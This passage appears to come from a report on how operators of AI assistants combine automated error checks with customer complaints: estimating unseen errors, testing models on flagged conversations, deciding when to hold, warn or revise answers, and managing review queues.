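Comparisons of interruption rates should also be between customers with similar experience, because new users interrupt less often. At the rates Anthropic reports, if new users' share of turns rose from half to three-quarters, the interruption rate would fall from 7% to 6% even if neither the agent nor anyone's behavior changed.

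## Combining automated checks with human signals and acting on a flag

Automated checks and customer complaints are both imperfect evidence, but an operator learns more by comparing them for each answer. Suppose the kitchen shop's assistant gives 10,000 answers, and 2% contain an error. The shop's grader performs as Qwen-3-32B did on AuthenHallu, catching 64.5% of errors and wrongly flagging 17.1% of sound answers. Suppose also that customers object to 10% of the faulty answers and 0.5% of the sound ones. If the grader and the customers make their mistakes independently, the answers divide as follows:

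| Who flagged the answer | Answers | With an error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 21 | 13 | About 60% |
| Only the check | 1,786 | 116 | 6.5% |
| Only the customer | 48 | 7 | 15% |
| Neither | 8,145 | 64 | 0.8% |

The shop should start with the 21 answers that both flagged, but these contain only 13 of the 200 errors. More than half of the errors are in the group that only the check flagged, mixed in with 1,670 sound answers. Almost a third are in answers that neither flagged.

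### What each case suggests

The likely explanation for agreement or disagreement depends on the type of error.

| Who flagged it | Factual error | Groundedness error | Memory failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | A mistake about something the user knows and a source records | The answer contradicts a document the user also has, such as an order email | The answer contradicts something the user said earlier and now repeats |
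| Only the check | The user doesn't know the fact, such as American mains voltage | The user never saw the passage, as with the three-day refund | The assistant misused a note in a way the user didn't notice |
| Only the person | The grader has learned the same mistake | The source is out of date, as with the £4.99 charge, or the user misread it | The stored note is wrong, as with Leeds |
| Neither | A confident error on an obscure subject | The check found support but missed an exception on another page | The assistant forgot something, and the answer looks normal without it |

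Any flag can also be a false alarm, and who can settle that depends on the case. Dana is the best authority on where she lives, so the shop can accept "It's Bristol" without a reviewer. But it should check a customer's credit limit against its own records rather than take the customer's word for it. An ordinary employee can settle most groundedness disputes by reading the returns page.

Expert review is most useful when the right answer takes professional knowledge and a mistake could hurt someone. If the check flags a claim about electrical safety and the customer doesn't object, an electrician should still review it, because the customer's silence is almost worthless as evidence. An electrician should also review such a claim if the customer disputes it and the check passes it. Even when both flag an answer, their corrections may differ. If a customer insists on 230 volts and the grader's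 source gives 120, the two flags don't establish which voltage is right.

For answers that neither flagged, expert time is best spent on a small random sample, weighted toward subjects where errors do the most damage.

### Repairing answers with and without feedback

A user's objection can also help a model correct its answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests how much it helps and whether an LLM grader detects the improvement.

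The researchers began with 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer. One swapped a cause and its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a logical condition. In their example of an omission, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. For each error, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual message from a pretend user explaining how to fix it. People reviewed 64 of the altered answers and judged 92.2% of them to be wrong.

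The researchers also used 1,000 examples of real feedback from publicly shared conversations. A model kept only feedback that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, which was 47.9%. For example, if a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, the model would drop that feedback. A person reviewed 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%.

A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then each rewrote every faulty answer twice, once with the user's message and once without it. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the user's message and judged whether each rewrite had fixed the problem.

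| Answers fixed | Large, no feedback | Large, with feedback | Small, no feedback | Small, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

(For the small model on planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% instead.)

Feedback helped in every case. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two rewrites without being shown the user's message, it often chose the one made without feedback. For the large model's rewrites of planted errors, it chose that one 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2% of the time. Both rewrites may have fixed the error, so this choice isn't necessarily a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked separately at pairs where only the rewrite made with feedback had fixed the error.

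| Pairs with one fixed answer | Number | Grader preferred the fixed answer | Preferred the other | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted errors, small model | 574 | 80.9% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real complaints, large model | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real complaints, small model | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

One explanation is that a model struggles to recognize a correction it couldn't have made itself. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's pairs. It chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix that error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed the feedback. An operator that uses similar models to repair and grade answers may therefore miss the same errors at both steps.

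The grader could usually detect the planted errors when nothing else had changed, though. It chose the original answer over the corrupted version at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error, so it missed too few errors to explain the 54.6%. Rewriting also changes tone and layout, and the rewrites made without feedback contained relatively more changes of style, which probably affected its choices. The paper's title therefore seems too strong, because the grader could detect most of these errors but gave them too little weight when judging the whole answer.

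The results for real complaints are much less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro decided which answers counted as fixed, and human labels agreed with it only weakly, with a kappa of 0.24 on 63 cases, compared with 0.81 on planted errors. An answer can also follow a user's correction and still be wrong, so the grader may sometimes have been right to prefer the other one. I read the 34% as evidence that users and graders often favor different answers, not as proof that the grader is wrong two times out of three. No human comparison of the pairs exists to settle this because the researchers found the task too difficult for people.

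The study also suggests that training on feedback often made models worse in Liu, Zhang and Choi's experiments because the graders undervalued the corrections. That may be part of the reason, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues only rewrote answers and didn't train a model on the results.

### What each judge knew

These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that its web-browsing grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than human assessors did, but people and graders had very different information in the two comparisons.

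OpenAI's assessors were checking claims from other people's conversations. They could get bored, and on public facts they had no advantage over a grader that could search the web. In the comparison of rewrites, the grader had no web access and no message from the user, and it had to weigh accuracy against clarity and tone. The user knew what they had asked for and might already have run the code.

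The simulated users knew even more, because the model that planted each error also wrote the complaint about it. The results on planted errors therefore show how much it helps to know what is wrong, but not how often real customers know.

An operator can therefore trust a grader on public facts if the grader has a good source, and trust customers on their own details. When the operator repairs an answer after a complaint, it should give the grader the complaint and ask whether the new answer resolves it and whether anything else got worse. Asking only which answer is better makes the mistake in the study more likely.

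More detailed feedback also helps more. In a smaller test, a bare "wrong" raised the share of fixed answers by about 3 to 10 percentage points, a message that explained the problem without the solution raised it by about 6 to 17, and the full explanation raised it by about 9 to 32. For reversed causes and effects, a bare "wrong" lowered the large model's success rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. More detail probably helps with automated flags too, so the software should pass the contradicting passage, along with the risk score, to the model that rewrites the answer.

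### Estimating the errors that neither source found

The overlap between two sources gives a rough estimate of the errors both missed. Suppose that in one month, reviewers confirm 60 errors found by the checks and 25 reported by users, and that 15 of these are the same errors. The checks found 15 of the 25 errors that users reported, or 60%. If they found 60% of all errors, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. In general,

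estimated total = errors found by checks × errors found by users / errors found by both,

which here is 60 × 25 / 15 = 100. The two sources found 60 + 25 − 15 = 70 different errors, leaving 30 that nobody has seen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

With an overlap of only 15, the true total could be anywhere from about 80 to 140 because of chance alone. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the checks are equally likely to find an error whether or not a user reports it, but often the checks and users both find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

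| | Errors | Found by checks | Found by users | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 35 | 20 | 14 |
| Subtle | 125 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 175 | 60 | 25 | 15 |

The totals in the last three columns are the same as before, so the formula still gives 100. But there are really 175 errors, and 105 of them are unseen instead of 30.

The formula can also overestimate the number of errors. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 about public facts and 50 about customers' own details. The checks find 40 of the first kind and 10 of the second, while users find 5 and 25. If the checks and users find errors independently within each kind, both find 4 + 5 = 9 of the same errors, and the formula gives 50 × 30 / 9, or about 167.

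Calculating each group separately corrects both examples. In practice, an operator can group errors by subject or type but can't easily tell which unseen errors are subtle. Small groups also make the estimate unstable. In the table, one more subtle error in the overlap would cut that group's estimate from 125 to about 63.

The way an operator collects its data can create dependence too. If staff run a check only after a customer complains, almost every complaint will appear in both lists, and the estimate of unseen errors will be far too low. If an inline check holds an answer back, the customer cannot report it. The calculation should include only delivered answers that the check would have examined with or without a complaint, and the operator should wait long enough for late complaints to arrive.

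Even then, the estimate leaves out errors that neither source can detect, which might include an outdated warranty period on the shop's own page. A human review of randomly chosen unflagged answers is better evidence. The overlap formula is still useful as a quick warning, because a small overlap between two lists usually means that many errors are missing from both.

### Testing new models on conversations that users flagged

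Developers can turn complaints about an old model into test questions for a new one. After removing identifying details, OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations that users of its earlier models flagged as containing factual errors. It measures how often the new model makes any factual error and how often the model repeats the specific error the user flagged. If Dana had flagged the 230-volt claim and a new model correctly said 120 but invented the kettle's wattage, the answer would count as an error on the first measure only.

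| New model | Compared with | Any factual error | The flagged error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors | Repeated significantly less often |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors | Repeated significantly less often |

Within the GPT-5.6 family, larger models tended to do better than smaller ones. OpenAI reports that Astra's gains were largest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, report the same test for the company's October models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, whose system card is dated November 17.

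A more widely reported figure for Astra seems to come from a different test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". OpenAI also says that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities in one evaluation. The benchmark rates differ by about the same factor, so the benchmark probably covers what the model claims it can do, such as whether it can open a file, rather than the errors that users flagged.

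That figure also changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that within hours of publication Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, and that both later returned to their original values. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact setup. That may well be true, but a two-point change halves a 4% rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to Forlini that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of test items.

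OpenAI's method of choosing flagged conversations somewhat favors new models. For example, an old model and an equally good new one might each always get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, with 20 of those questions in common. If users of the old model flag all its errors and OpenAI retests both models on those 100 questions, the old model will fail all 100 and the new one will fail 20. Adding conversations flagged by the new model's users would make the comparison fairer.

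The rates also can't show how often a model errs in ordinary traffic, because every test conversation is one where an earlier model went wrong and a user noticed. Suppose a model errs on 40% of such requests, which make up 0.5% of traffic, and on 2% of everything else. Its overall error rate is 2.19%. A new model that halved the first rate and left the second unchanged would look twice as good on the flagged conversations, but its overall rate would be 2.09%, and most users would notice no difference.

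OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior start from a random sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but the sample excludes users who don't allow their data to be used to improve models, as well as conversations that contain images or other media.

The second measure is probably more useful for a smaller operator. The shop doesn't need a representative sample to find out whether its new assistant still sends couriers to old addresses.

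### When to act on a flag

Whether to act depends on how likely the error is and what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged answer contains an error, *F* the cost of acting on a sound answer, and *M* the cost of letting an error through. If acting always prevents the harm, then on average

cost of acting = (1 − *p*)*F*

cost of not acting = *pM*.

Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to

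*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose holding back a sound answer about voltage costs the shop £2 in staff time and customer patience, while letting a wrong one through costs £38 for a ruined kettle and its return. The threshold for holding an answer is then 2 / (2 + 38), or 5%. In the first table of this section, 6.5% of the answers flagged only by the check contained an error. If the same share applies to answers about voltage, the shop should hold one even when only the check flags it. An answer that exaggerates a kettle's popularity might cost the shop 50p. The threshold would then be 2 / (2 + 0.50), or 80%, and the shop should usually let the answer through.

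The probability must come from labeled answers in the operator's own traffic, not from the grader's confidence estimate. *M* should also include any injury or loss to the customer, even if the shop never has to pay for it.

Few actions prevent all the harm. If an action prevents only a share *s* of it, the threshold becomes *F* / (*F* + *sM*). Suppose a visible warning on the voltage answer prevents 30% of the harm when the answer is wrong, but costs 20p when the answer is sound because it irritates customers. The warning is worth showing when *p* exceeds 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.3 × 38), or about 1.7%. Holding the answer costs more when the answer is sound but prevents all the harm when it is wrong, and it becomes the cheaper choice at about 6.3%. The shop should therefore do nothing below 1.7%, show a warning between 1.7% and 6.3%, and hold the answer above that.

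An error in memory does more harm because the assistant may use it again. If the Leeds note would cause six more wrong answers, each doing £10 of harm, the total is £60. Asking Dana "Are you still in Leeds?" might do 10p of harm by annoying her, so it is worth asking even if the chance that she has moved is only 0.2%. But an assistant that applied this rule to every stored fact would ask constantly, and each question would annoy the user more than the last. It makes sense to ask only when the note is about to affect something that matters, such as a courier booking.

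### Choosing what to do

| Action | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The claim could do serious harm, or the agent is about to take an action it can't undo | Customers wait for sound answers |
| Revise | There is good evidence of the right answer | The new version contains a new error |
| Warn | The claim is doubtful, and the user can check it | Users stop reading warnings |
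| Correct a memory | A user contradicts a saved fact about themselves | The system saves a joke or a temporary change as permanent |
| Escalate | The decision needs expertise or authority | The queue is too long to help in time |
| Add a regression test | Someone has confirmed the error, and it could affect other users | The tests fill up with one customer's preferences |

A regression test is a stored case that the operator reruns after each change to the assistant to check whether an old error has come back.

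One complaint may require several of these actions. When Dana writes "It's Bristol", the shop has to move the courier booking before Thursday and correct the memory. It should also add the case to its scripted memory tests and have them check the address in the booking rather than the wording of the reply.

Some complaints need only one fix. If a customer reports that return postage no longer costs £4.99, the shop should correct the page that lists the price, not the assistant. If a customer wants the pasta recipe to be vegan, the shop can revise the answer and perhaps save the preference, but it shouldn't change other customers' recipes. About half of the feedback in the real conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied applied only to the person who gave it, so an operator that turned every complaint into a general rule would make many answers worse.

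Revised answers need another check before delivery. People who reviewed rewrites for Don-Yehiya and colleagues said they couldn't be sure the rewrites had introduced no new errors. Replacing only the faulty sentence makes this check easier. If there is no good evidence for a replacement, the assistant can remove the claim and say it couldn't confirm it.

### Review queues

The cost formula treats each flag separately, but the same reviewers have to handle all of them. At the rates in the first table, the check flags 1,807 of every 10,000 answers, which would take about 120 hours to review at four minutes each. If the shop gives 10,000 answers a day and has three reviewers who each read for six hours, they can review only 270 flags a day, and the backlog grows by more than 1,500.

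Delays become long even before reviewers reach their limit, because flags arrive unevenly. In a standard model of a queue with random arrivals, the average time from flag to decision is

1 / (reviews possible per hour − flags arriving per hour).

If reviewers can handle 30 flags an hour and 15 arrive, the average wait for a reviewed answer is four minutes. At 27 flags an hour it is 20 minutes, and at 29 it is an hour. An operator that holds answers until someone has reviewed them therefore needs spare reviewer capacity and a rule for what happens when the wait gets too long. Releasing the answer without review would defeat the purpose of holding it, so the assistant could send the parts that passed the check and tell the customer that an employee will confirm the rest.

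When there are too many flags, reviewers should start where they can prevent the most harm per minute, which is roughly

priority = *p* × *M* / review time.

| Flag | Probability of error | Harm | Review time | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier going to an old address, flagged by both | 60% | £10 | 1 minute | £6.00 |
| Voltage claim, flagged by the check | 6.5% | £38 | 2 minutes | £1.24 |
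| Kettle's popularity, flagged by both | 60% | £0.50 | 3 minutes | £0.10 |

The courier flag also has a deadline, since a correction on Friday would be useless. Sorting the flags only by probability would rank the remark about popularity equal to the courier flag and above the voltage claim, even though the voltage claim is the one that could damage something.

Grouping similar flags saves reviewers more time than working faster does. If forty customers received the same wrong voltage, a reviewer needs to settle the question only once, and software can then correct all forty answers.

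Overload probably makes reviewers less accurate as well. A person who has dismissed thirty false alarms may dismiss the next flag without reading it, as users of Claude Code seem to do with permission requests. The operator can measure this by adding a few answers with known errors to the queue. If reviewers start missing them, the operator should raise the threshold for low-harm flags or hire more reviewers, because the current reviewers would not read extra flags properly.

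Reviewers should keep some time for the random sample of unflagged answers even when hundreds of flags are waiting, although only about one in 127 unflagged answers contains an error at the rates in the first table.
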